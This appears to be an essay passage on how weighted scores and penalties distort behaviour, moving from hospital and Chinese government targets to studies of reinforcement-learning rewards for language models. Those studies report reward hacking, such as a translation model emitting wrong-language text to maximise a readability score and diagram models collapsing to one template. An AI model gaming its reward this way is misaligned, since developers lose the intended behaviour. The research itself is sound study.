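
Hospitals stood to lose much less money for deaths than for readmissions. A separate Medicare programme adjusts payments for several aspects of quality, including deaths within 30 days, and critics of the readmission penalties estimate that a high death rate could lower a hospital's payments by about 0.2%. The maximum deduction for readmissions was some 15 times as large. This suggests that a hospital with a limited budget would try to reduce readmissions first, although the ratio does not show how much one more death or one more readmission would change its payments.

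The two indicators can also conflict. A patient who dies at home a week after discharge can't be readmitted, so the death keeps the readmission rate down. More importantly, when a returning patient needs a hospital bed, a hospital under pressure might instead treat them in the emergency department and send them home, or delay admission until the thirtieth day has passed. But better planning before discharge could reduce both readmissions and deaths, just as a new adviser at the support desk can become both faster and more careful.

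Gupta and colleagues (2018) reported in *JAMA Cardiology* what looked like a harmful trade-off between readmissions and deaths. They followed 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals from 2006 to 2014, and adjusted for differences between patients. The 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once the penalties were in force, while the 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. If the programme caused both changes, then for every 1,000 patients it prevented 16 readmissions and led to 14 more deaths.

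Comparing death rates before and after a policy can't separate its effect from that of other changes in the same years. Wadhera and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA*, tried to allow for this with data on about eight million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. They measured how fast deaths after discharge were rising before the programme and tested whether the rise then sped up. For heart failure, the death rate in the 30 days after discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the announcement, by 0.49 points after the announcement, and by another 0.52 points after the penalties began. The last increase exceeds the earlier trend by 0.25 points, or one extra death for every 400 patients. They found that deaths also rose faster for pneumonia, but not for heart attacks.

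The result depended on whether Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths from admission or from discharge. When they counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant change from the earlier trend for any of the three conditions. Deaths after discharge can rise without more people dying if hospitals discharge dying patients sooner, for example to a hospice, because some deaths that would have occurred in hospital then occur after discharge.

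Khera and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Network Open*, reported that deaths from heart failure in the 30 days after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2% between 2006 and 2014, while deaths in hospital fell. They found that the rise after discharge had begun before the programme and did not change pace when Congress announced the programme or when the penalties started. Doctors were also treating more of the milder cases without admitting them, so the patients they did admit may have been sicker in ways that the records did not capture.

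Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017), also in *JAMA*, looked for harm by comparing hospitals with each other. If hospitals cut readmissions by turning away people who needed a bed, the death rate should have risen most where readmissions fell most. The relationship was weak, and hospitals with larger falls in readmissions had, if anything, slightly better trends in deaths. This counts against widespread harm, although good discharge planning at many hospitals could conceal harmful refusals at a few.

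Even the programme's benefit is disputed. During the same years, Medicare changed its electronic claims so that hospitals could list more diagnoses for each patient. This made patients look sicker on paper, which lowered the risk-adjusted readmission rate without any change in who came back. Ody and colleagues (2019), in *Health Affairs*, estimated that this explained about half of the fall that others had credited to the programme.

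More people with heart failure died soon after leaving hospital, but the evidence that the penalties caused the extra deaths is weak. The strongest finding of harm disappears when researchers count deaths from admission rather than discharge, and the comparison between hospitals suggests the opposite. However, these studies cannot rule out a small effect. The programme covered nearly all sizeable hospitals at once, so there was no good comparison group of unpenalised hospitals.

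### English waiting-time targets

England allowed a better comparison, because Scotland and Wales run their own health services. From 2001 to 2005, the English government gave every hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) between zero and three stars. A trust had to meet a few key targets, mostly for waiting times, before a wider set of quality indicators could make much difference to its rating. Trusts with three stars gained more independence, while the chief executive of a trust with no stars could lose their job.

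Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this a regime of targets and terror. According to the published figures, it worked very well. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004. Long waits for planned operations fell sharply in England but not in Wales, which had no comparable system.

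Bevan and Hood then ask how far these figures can be trusted, and collect evidence of several kinds of gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. At some services, the number of recorded responses was high just under eight minutes and dropped abruptly just after. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, had earlier found that nine hospital trusts improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting about 6,000 patients.

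Effort also moved away from patients whom no target covered. The eye hospital in Bristol had a target for shortening the wait for first appointments but none for follow-ups, so it cancelled or delayed follow-ups to make room. According to evidence given to Parliament, at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result. This is an unusually clear example of what Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted, because first and follow-up appointments compete for the same doctors' time.

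These cases prove that gaming and neglect occurred, but they can't show how common either was, because most come from inspections and inquiries, and inspectors tend to go where they suspect a problem. Estimating how common they were required looking at all hospitals.

*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) used national data to test several ways in which hospitals might have met the four-hour target at patients' expense, by neglecting other work or gaming the count. Waiting times improved dramatically, and the study found no evidence of any of these harms. Its tests could detect only harm that left a trace in the data, so they might have missed a patient whom staff moved to a ward after 3 hours and 55 minutes and who then waited there for treatment.

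Propper and colleagues (2010) reached a similar conclusion about planned operations in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. They compared England with Scotland, and then English hospitals that were far from meeting the targets with those that were already close. They found that the targets reduced waiting times, and saw no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored work or that patients left in worse health.

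The most detailed evidence on the four-hour target comes from the cluster of waits that ended just before four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated the distribution of waiting times without the target, using times far from four hours, where the target should have had little influence. The excess of patients just before four hours and the shortage just after, relative to this estimate, show how many waits the target shortened and by how much. It shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes on average.

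Gruber, Hoe and Stoye tested whether hospitals had worked faster or altered records by looking at what else changed for the same patients. Doctors ordered more tests and treatment in the emergency department and admitted more patients to a ward, some of them perhaps only to end the recorded wait. Deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14%. Changing a recorded time does not prevent a death, so much of the cluster must represent real changes in care.

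Bevan and Hood and the later studies therefore disagree less than they first seem to. Bevan and Hood describe ambulance times, waiting lists and eye clinics, where the records were easy to change or an obvious group of patients had no target. The later studies mostly cover other services and average over many hospitals, so a few dozen people who lost their sight would not show up in them. On average, the English targets seem to have done more good than harm, at a time when long waits were a serious problem and the government was spending much more on health care.

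### Vetoes and death ceilings in China

Local officials in China have faced an outright veto, rather than the gate on a few targets that English chief executives faced. Edin (2003), in *State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China*, describes how county governments assessed township leaders. The leaders signed yearly contracts listing targets worth different numbers of points. Some targets, such as birth control and public order, carried a veto. An official who failed one of these could lose all credit for the year, whatever the results on economic growth or tax collection.

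Veto targets give officials a strong reason to make their reported results look good, especially when they supply the figures themselves. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) examined the promotion of Chinese mayors under the One Child Policy, which limited most couples to one child. Mayors who reported better enforcement were more likely to be promoted, but better performance on a measure of enforcement they could not manipulate did not predict promotion.

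Suárez Serrato and colleagues conclude that the government wanted to promote the best performers but underestimated how hard it was to verify the reports. Alternatively, the independent measure may have been less accurate, which would weaken its link with promotion even if mayors told the truth. The gap between the two measures is suggestive, but it is not direct evidence that anyone altered a figure.

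*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) studies a programme that China introduced in 2004 to reduce accidental deaths. Each province got a yearly ceiling on deaths from each of several kinds of accident, and exceeding any ceiling harmed its officials' chances of promotion.

They compared the number of deaths that each province reported with its ceiling. Officials can make roads and mines safer but can't decide exactly how many people die, so without manipulation, about as many reports should fall just above the ceiling as just below it over many provinces and years. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 400 deaths and, with its safety measures, averages 400 deaths a year. If the deaths are independent of each other, there is about a 19% chance of a total between 391 and 400, and about the same chance of one between 401 and 410.

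Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp break at the ceiling. In each category of accident, many reports were at or just under it and very few were just over. This is hard to explain unless some officials changed the count or moved deaths to another category or year. Officials close to the limit might have made a special effort near the end of the year, for example by closing mines in December, but some provinces would still have ended up slightly over, because a single bad accident could undo that effort.

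Some of the decline in accidents may have been real despite the break. Provinces that also gave their city officials incentives for safety saw larger declines in reported deaths, which could reflect either safer workplaces or more thorough concealment. A province with few deaths tended to get a lower ceiling the next year, just as Soviet managers who exceeded their targets got higher ones. In theory, this gave officials well below their ceiling a reason to report more deaths than had occurred, but Fisman and Wang found no sign that they did.

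### Altered records and lost effort

Fisman and Wang found signs of manipulation using only the reported deaths and the ceilings. An abrupt change in the records at a known threshold is good evidence because few other causes change abruptly exactly there. The method works best when the threshold has no other significance and the outcome depends partly on chance. It is of little use for detecting falsification far from the threshold, so a province that hid 50 deaths and finished well under its ceiling would not stand out.

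Misallocated effort does not produce a break in the data at a threshold. To find it, researchers need a record of the work that the score ignored, and often nobody kept one because that work was not scored. The harm in Bristol became known because someone later counted the patients who had missed their follow-up appointments. Researchers also need to compare similar organisations without the score. The dispute over heart failure has lasted because deaths were recorded but the comparison was poor. A study that reports no harm is therefore weaker evidence against misallocated effort than a break at a threshold is for manipulation.

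Even where researchers can show that a score changed behaviour, they can seldom tell whether the weight or the penalty was responsible. Medicare gave readmissions a large weight and attached a penalty with no matching reward. The English government gave waiting times priority over other indicators and threatened chief executives with dismissal in the same reform. China made accidental deaths count for more and imposed the ceilings on them at the same time. In each case, no one observed the same kind of penalty with a lower weight, which might have produced either more distortion or less.

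The American star ratings may offer a cleaner test from 2027. If CMS only replaces the four-star cap with an automatic deduction, the penalty will change while the group weights stay the same. Researchers could compare hospitals just below the safety cut-off, which lose a star, with almost identical hospitals just above it, and see whether the first group later improves safety at the expense of other care. Because the cut-off depends on other hospitals' results, hospitals would find it hard to place themselves just above it, which would make the comparison fairer. But hospitals well above the cut-off would also have reason to keep their safety scores well clear of it, and the comparison would miss that response.

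## Training experiments that vary the weights

A developer can train copies of one model on rewards that differ only in their weights, a comparison that researchers who study hospitals and governments usually lack. Most experiments of this kind train small language models with GRPO, which compares each output's total reward with its group's average.

### The component that varies most

Ichihara and colleagues work out how strongly GRPO favours components that vary widely. They prove that, in a very large group, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

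$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here σ_i is the component's standard deviation, X_i is the sum of its covariances with the other components, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. If the components are uncorrelated, X_i is zero and the expression reduces to σ_i/σ.

If two uncorrelated components have equal nominal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1. The components' correlations with the total are therefore 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring these gives shares of influence of 4% and 96%, so the model learns almost entirely from the second component. Two indicators in a rating would have the same split if their spreads differed by a factor of five.

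A component may vary a lot only because it is noisy. In one of Ichihara and colleagues' tests, a program chose repeatedly among 50 options. It received three rewards, each higher on average for better options, with noise that had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly, or not at all, from the two less noisy rewards. GRPO gives noisy measures more weight, not less as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

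In the main test, Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about three billion parameters each to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score falls when a text contains difficult Japanese words. They compared GRPO with their own method, MO-GRPO, which converts each reward to a z-score within the group before adding them together. They used another language model to judge whether each translation was better than the original model's.

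| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
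| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. Some of the Llama model's outputs were no longer in Japanese. One was a plain English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. Normalising the two scores separately prevented this. The evidence that translations improved is weaker, because no people rated them. The Qwen model's two scores hardly changed under MO-GRPO, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time, so the judge must have responded to something that neither score measures.

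The researchers counted wrong-language outputs only for translation into Chinese. The original Llama model produced text in a language other than Chinese for 14.7% of the sentences. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%.

The readability score was also faulty regardless of its weight, because it gave full marks to text in the wrong language. When Ichihara and colleagues gave a very bad readability score to any output that wasn't Chinese, ordinary GRPO produced the wrong language only 1.2% of the time. The judge then preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. The damage required both a faulty measure and too much weight on that measure, and correcting either problem removed most of the damage.

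Giving rewards equal influence doesn't guarantee that any of them will improve. In a third test, a reward model that tends to favour long answers competed with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the Llama model's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when the two rewards conflict and both matter, but a developer who wanted a particular compromise would still have to choose weights.

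### Different results, same advantage

GRPO also loses information when it normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and two outputs per prompt. On one prompt the outputs have totals of 0 and 1, and on another 0 and 2. The better output gets an advantage of 0.71 on both prompts, although it met one requirement on the first and two on the second. (They compute the standard deviation with one less than the number of outputs. With the formula used for the support desk, the advantage would be 1 both times.)

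GDPO first normalises each reward within the group, as MO-GRPO does. It then adds the normalised rewards, using the nominal weights, and rescales the resulting advantages across all the prompts in a batch. Before this rescaling, the better output has an advantage of 0.71 on the first prompt and 1.41 on the second.

Separate normalisation can also change how outputs to a single prompt rank. Suppose the support desk's automated assistant gets 1 point for a fix that works and 1 for being short, with no penalties. The table shows four replies to one customer and their GDPO advantages before the rescaling.

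| Reply | Works | Short | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working fix, long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong fix, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong fix, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong fix, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO gives the only working reply no more credit than the two short ones, while GDPO gives it more because dividing by the standard deviation adds weight to a component on which few replies differ. This helps the manager here only by luck, since the same rule would favour brevity if half the replies worked and only one was short.

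Nor can it break every tie. If each output meets exactly one of two equally weighted requirements, the two z-scores cancel and every advantage is zero. (Liu and colleagues cite a case like this, with three outputs, as one in which GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but at equal weights it does not.)

One experiment compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, where a model must choose the right software function and write the request in a set format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 30.2%, with 76.3% of outputs in the correct format. GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. A third version, which added the rewards first but did not divide by the standard deviation, reached 29.3% accuracy and never learned the format.

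The experiment closest to the desk's conflict between speed and care used competition mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model earned one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before this training, it solved 55.4% of problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, but 85.6% of its answers were over the limit. With equal weights on the two rewards, GRPO reduced accuracy to 50.2% and the share of answers over the limit to 2.1%, while GDPO reduced accuracy to 53.1% and the share over the limit to 0.2%. When a smaller model was trained, its length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while accuracy fell and recovered only later.

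Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length, expecting the model to give more priority to correct answers. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to AIME problems exceeded the length limit, and the rate clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that a model will pursue the easier reward unless the difference in weights is large enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

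One possible reason is the way GRPO normalises rewards. When a problem is so hard that every sampled answer is wrong, only the length reward differs between answers. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight on length, so a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1. Liu and colleagues used dynamic sampling, which skips some uninformative prompts, so it is unclear how often this happened in their runs. The explanation also doesn't cover GDPO, which applies the weights after normalising each reward.

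Gating the length reward on correctness worked better than lowering its weight. Under the original rule, a short wrong answer earned as much as a long right one. Liu and colleagues changed the rule so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was right. GDPO then reached 57.7% on AIME, above the model's starting accuracy, with 12.3% of answers over the length limit. GRPO reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers, as expected from the exchange rate.

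Adding an indicator had mixed results. Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors to the rewards for passing tests and for length. On problems from the CodeContests collection, the share of faulty programs with GDPO fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the share of tests passed hardly changed. On Taco, the share of faulty programs fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

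Sometimes a reward is useful only when combined with a second one. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) use GDPO to train a model that turns MIDI files, which list the notes of a piece, into short music programs. A model can maximise a reward for accuracy by copying the piece note by note, in code that is hard to edit. The researchers therefore also reward readable code, and give a program that fails to run a negative score on both rewards.

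### Rewards that overlap

Normalising each reward separately gives them equal spread, but adding correlated rewards still counts the shared part twice. A gate like the one on length creates such a correlation, because a wrong answer scores zero on both rewards.

Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out how this changes the weights. They transform the normalised rewards into uncorrelated parts, each as close as possible to one of the originals. If w is the list of nominal weights and Σ the table of correlations between the rewards, a weighted sum gives these parts the effective weights

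$$\Sigma^{1/2}\,w$$

where Σ^{1/2} is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself. For nominal weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, the effective weights are 1.11 and 0.79. The lighter reward then counts for about 71% as much as the heavier one, although the designer wrote 50%.

Their method, WAS-PO, reverses this by multiplying the normalised rewards by Σ^{−1/2} before adding them, so that the uncorrelated parts get the nominal weights. In the same example, this gives the normalised rewards weights of 0.99 and 0.20. The lighter reward loses most of its weight because the heavier one already measures much of the same thing.

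At higher correlations, the correction goes past zero. If the nominal weights are a and b, with a the larger, the lighter reward gets a negative weight when the correlation ρ satisfies

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

Above a certain threshold, training lowers the reward with the smaller weight. The threshold is 0.8 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. This drop never happens when the weights are equal.

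This distortion did occur when Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems. A right answer had a weight of 1, and stating it in a prescribed form had a weight of 0.3 but counted only if the answer was right. Early in training, the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98. At that level, the correction gives correctness a weight of 2.94 and format a weight of −2.01, so a right answer in the wrong form got a higher advantage than one in the prescribed form. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Dropping the format didn't make right answers count as wrong, because the grading program accepted the last number in the text as the answer.

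As the format disappeared, the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50. WAS-PO uses a slowly updated average of past correlations, so it kept penalising the format for longer than the current outputs justified. Under GDPO, accuracy and format both improved, so the correction caused the collapse.

On tool calling, the correction raised the weighted training reward when there were three or four rewards, but it did not improve accuracy on new prompts. The next table gives averages over all the runs the researchers recorded. For accuracy with four rewards, they recorded only two runs per method. The training rewards are comparable only within a row.

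| Number of rewards | Training reward: GDPO | WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

Plain GRPO had the highest accuracy in two of the three settings, though its lead over GDPO was tiny. WAS-PO also normalises rewards across the whole batch instead of within each prompt, and nobody tested the two changes separately with three or four rewards. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend their method for improving accuracy.

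### What the weights were meant to weigh

These methods correct GRPO in different directions because they assume different meanings for a weight, a choice that Olaleye and colleagues set out. If the designer chose the weights for the raw rewards, adding the raw rewards is correct, and neither a large spread nor a high correlation needs adjustment. GRPO follows those weights within each prompt, although dividing by the group's standard deviation gives some prompts more influence than others. Normalising each reward separately would then distort the weights, because it divides each weight by the standard deviation of its reward.

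A designer may instead want each reward to have a certain share of influence, regardless of its variance or units. In that case, GRPO distorts the weights and MO-GRPO corrects them. WAS-PO goes further and applies the weights to what each reward measures that the others don't. Munda and Nardo found the same confusion between weights as importance and weights as exchange rates in country indices.

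In the translation test, the Llama model's accuracy and readability scores added up to 1.32 before training, 1.50 after GRPO and 1.35 after MO-GRPO. GRPO was therefore better than MO-GRPO at maximising the researchers' sum, but it produced worse translations. It raised readability by 0.23 and lowered accuracy by 0.05, and the researchers had no reason to think that trade was worthwhile. The fault was in the formula, which rewarded the trade by adding two scores with unrelated scales.

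Normalising each component separately can discard a deliberate choice of scale when the units do mean something. Suppose the support assistant's penalty for a wrong fix is a separate component, worth −6 or 0. Its z-scores would be the same if the penalty were −60. Ichihara and colleagues present this insensitivity to scale as an advantage because developers don't have to tune each reward. But if a developer had set the penalty to match the harm of a wrong fix, its size would have no effect unless they added a weight after the normalisation.

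### Equal and unequal weights for process diagrams

The most extensive comparison of weights concerns a specialised task, drawing diagrams of business processes from written descriptions. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on three kinds of quality:

- Syntax is the average of 16 checks on whether the diagram obeys the rules of the notation.
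- Clarity is the average of 15 measures of how easy the diagram is to understand, most of which favour small and simple diagrams.
- Fidelity is the average of seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

The reward was a weighted average of scores for the three kinds of quality. One version weighted them equally, and three others each gave one kind three times the weight of each of the others. These four versions scored a diagram −1 if software couldn't read it or if it was trivially small. A fifth version used equal weights but scored such invalid diagrams 0. As a check, the researchers also programmed the first version a second time, which made six rewards in all.

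They used each reward to train two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. They trained each model from two starting points, its general-purpose version and a version fine-tuned on example diagrams. They tested every result with and without a filter that forces outputs into a valid text format. This gives 48 configurations but apparently only 24 trained models, because they applied the filter only after training.

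The table gives results for the fine-tuned models without the filter. "Valid" is the number of readable diagrams from 105 test descriptions, and the quality scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

| Reward | Llama: syntax | Clarity | Fidelity | Valid | Qwen: syntax | Clarity | Fidelity | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
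| Equal, penalty −1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| The same, programmed separately | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.584 | 101 |
| Equal, penalty 0 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |
| Syntax × 3 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Clarity × 3 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
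| Fidelity × 3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

For Llama, tripling the weight on a quality made that quality worse than it was under equal weights in all three cases. Syntax fell furthest, from 0.926 to 0.662, and the model produced similar, poor diagrams whatever the description. For Qwen, extra weight on syntax made no significant difference to syntax, and extra weight on fidelity lowered fidelity. Extra weight on clarity raised clarity from 0.923 to 0.946, though syntax fell to 0.812. Rombach and colleagues' summary that emphasis fails to improve its target is therefore slightly too strong.

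All three rewards with unequal weights raised the clarity of Qwen's diagrams, whichever quality was weighted most heavily. Rombach and colleagues explain this by how easy each quality is to improve. A model can always draw a simpler diagram, but it has to learn the rules of the notation to improve syntax, and it has no access to the reference diagram that determines fidelity. This matches Liu and colleagues' finding about length and accuracy.

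However, results from the two equal-weight versions suggest that chance had a large effect. For any given diagram, both versions give the same reward, yet Llama's syntax score was 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other. When Llama started from its general-purpose form, the two scores were 0.664 and 0.839. Rombach and colleagues say these differences may come from random variation or small differences between the programs. Their significance tests compare scores across test descriptions, so they can't show whether a second training run with the same reward would have given a similar result.

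Changing which equal-weight version is used for comparison can reverse the conclusion. For the general-purpose Llama, all three unequal rewards improved the quality they favoured relative to the first equal-weight version, but only extra weight on fidelity did so relative to the second. The fine-tuned Llama's syntax score fell by 0.264, more than any gap between the two identical rewards, so the drop may be a real effect of the weights. Most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

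The penalty mattered for only one of the two fine-tuned models. Changing the score for an invalid diagram from −1 to 0 made no significant difference to Llama's quality scores, but Qwen's syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and its clarity score rose to 0.964. Qwen's syntax scores had a standard deviation of 0.002 because it had started using one simple template for every description. The number of valid diagrams did not fall, so the penalty had been affecting something other than validity.

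Rombach and colleagues suggest that a model needing to produce valid diagrams for many different descriptions can't rely on a single template. They also say Llama didn't need the penalty because invalid diagrams were already rare after fine-tuning. This is inconsistent with their own results, in which the fine-tuned Llama produced only 36 valid diagrams out of 105 and Qwen produced 78.

Group normalisation is another possible explanation. Suppose three valid diagrams score 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, and a fourth is invalid. With a penalty of −1, the standard deviation is 0.78, and the best and worst valid diagrams differ in advantage by 0.05. With a penalty of 0, the standard deviation is 0.35 and they differ by 0.12. Removing the penalty therefore more than doubles the advantage from small improvements in quality, including those from drawing simpler diagrams. This could have pushed Qwen towards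 its template, but it should have affected Llama too, so it doesn't explain why the two models differed. Penalties can also make a model stop answering, but this experiment could not test that because the models had no option to decline.

### Constraints and changing weights

Before GRPO existed, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on tasks such as controlling traffic and managing an epidemic, using deliberately flawed rewards. One type of flaw was misweighting, in which the reward counts the right things but gives them the wrong relative values. For example, a traffic reward might put too little weight on avoiding the sharp acceleration that wastes fuel. Across the types of flaw, more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly as capability increased.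 A small error in the weights that does little harm with a weak agent may therefore do more harm with a strong one.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied composites of several reward models. Each reward model is useful only up to a certain score, beyond which higher scores go with worse output. They found that this threshold depends on how the reward models are correlated, so a developer can't safely find it for each model separately and then add the models together.

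Researchers replaced fixed weights with constraints that keep each component within the range where it is useful. At the support desk, the manager might decide that a care grade above 8 mostly reflects polished phrasing. She would keep the weight on care while the average grade was below 8 and reduce it once the grade reached 8. The standard training method uses Lagrange multipliers, which act as weights that the training program adjusts according to how far each constraint is from being met. The developer no longer has to guess the weights but must find the thresholds, which requires an independent measure of quality.

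Later work suggests that adjusting the weights helps only some models. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared nine ways of combining objectives, including fixed weights, Lagrange multipliers and weights that change during training. They trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while conciseness and clarity improved. With a newer Qwen 3 model of similar size, fixed weights still led to a conflict, but almost all the other methods improved all three objectives. Accuracy fell in all but one of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their Lagrangian method was general, so the study did not directly test Moskovitz and colleagues' thresholds.

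Lu and Jiang explain the conflict with a rule for small training steps. If s is the combined score and η the size of the step, the average reward on objective m changes by approximately

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

where the covariance is across the model's current outputs to a prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if outputs with a high combined score also tend to do well on it, and gets worse if they tend to do badly.

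Suppose accuracy has a variance of 1, brevity has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.2. With equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the combined score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so training makes the model less accurate even though accuracy has a positive weight. Brevity's covariance with the score is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8, so brevity improves quickly. Doubling the weight on accuracy raises accuracy's covariance to 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so accuracy improves too.

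Separate normalisation would also fix this case. Both variances become 1 and the covariance becomes −0.6, so each objective has a covariance of 0.4 with the score. With only two equally weighted objectives, neither covariance with the score can be negative after this normalisation. This may not hold with three. If clarity also has a correlation of −0.6 with accuracy, accuracy's covariance with the score becomes 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. Two easy objectives that both conflict with a hard one can therefore outweigh it, even when all three have equal weights and equal spread.

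The covariance depends on the model's current outputs, so its sign can change during training. Weights that improve every objective in the first hundred steps may harm one of them later. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, monitors a version of this covariance for each objective and raises the objective's weight when the covariance falls below a target. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged.

On the MATH-500 test, accuracy ended at 0.358 under fixed weights, 0.149 below its peak, and at 0.435 under COVER, 0.101 below its peak. On a set of programming problems, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090. Where fixed weights already improved every objective, COVER finished at most 0.02 behind them on any one. The rule predicts only the next step, not where training will end. Lu and Jiang argue that the final result also depends on the model, for example on how likely it is to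 produce the best answer at all, because training can stall near solutions that satisfy only the easy objectives.

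## Training experiments that vary the penalties

The models that drew process diagrams had to produce a diagram every time, so a penalty for invalid ones could not make them decline to draw one, but a model that answers questions can always say that it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting marks for wrong answers in tests to encourage language models to admit when they don't know. Other researchers have since included such a deduction in the reward used to train models.

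### A penalty equal to the reward

TruthRL, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2025, gives a model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The penalty ratio is therefore 1, and the threshold for answering is 50%. According to Pan and colleagues, the method reduced hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by 19.1%.

Pan and colleagues also trained models with TruthRL as a baseline for their own method, TIAR. They trained on 656 questions, many beyond the model's knowledge, and tested the models on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 question sets. Their main measure was an F1 score, which falls when a model answers questions it should decline or declines questions it should answer.

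They published detailed results for six of the sets. On four of these, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher on both F1 and accuracy after TruthRL than after training on written examples of "I don't know". With a Qwen model of the same size, the two kinds of training gave similar F1 scores. Neither model ended up refusing everything.

TIAR gives more credit for declining harder questions. If a share p of the model's attempts at a question are right, TIAR adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of declining. This adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Pan and colleagues add it after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because a higher reward for declining would raise the group's average and so reduce the credit for a rare right answer to a hard question. When they changed the reward itself instead, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

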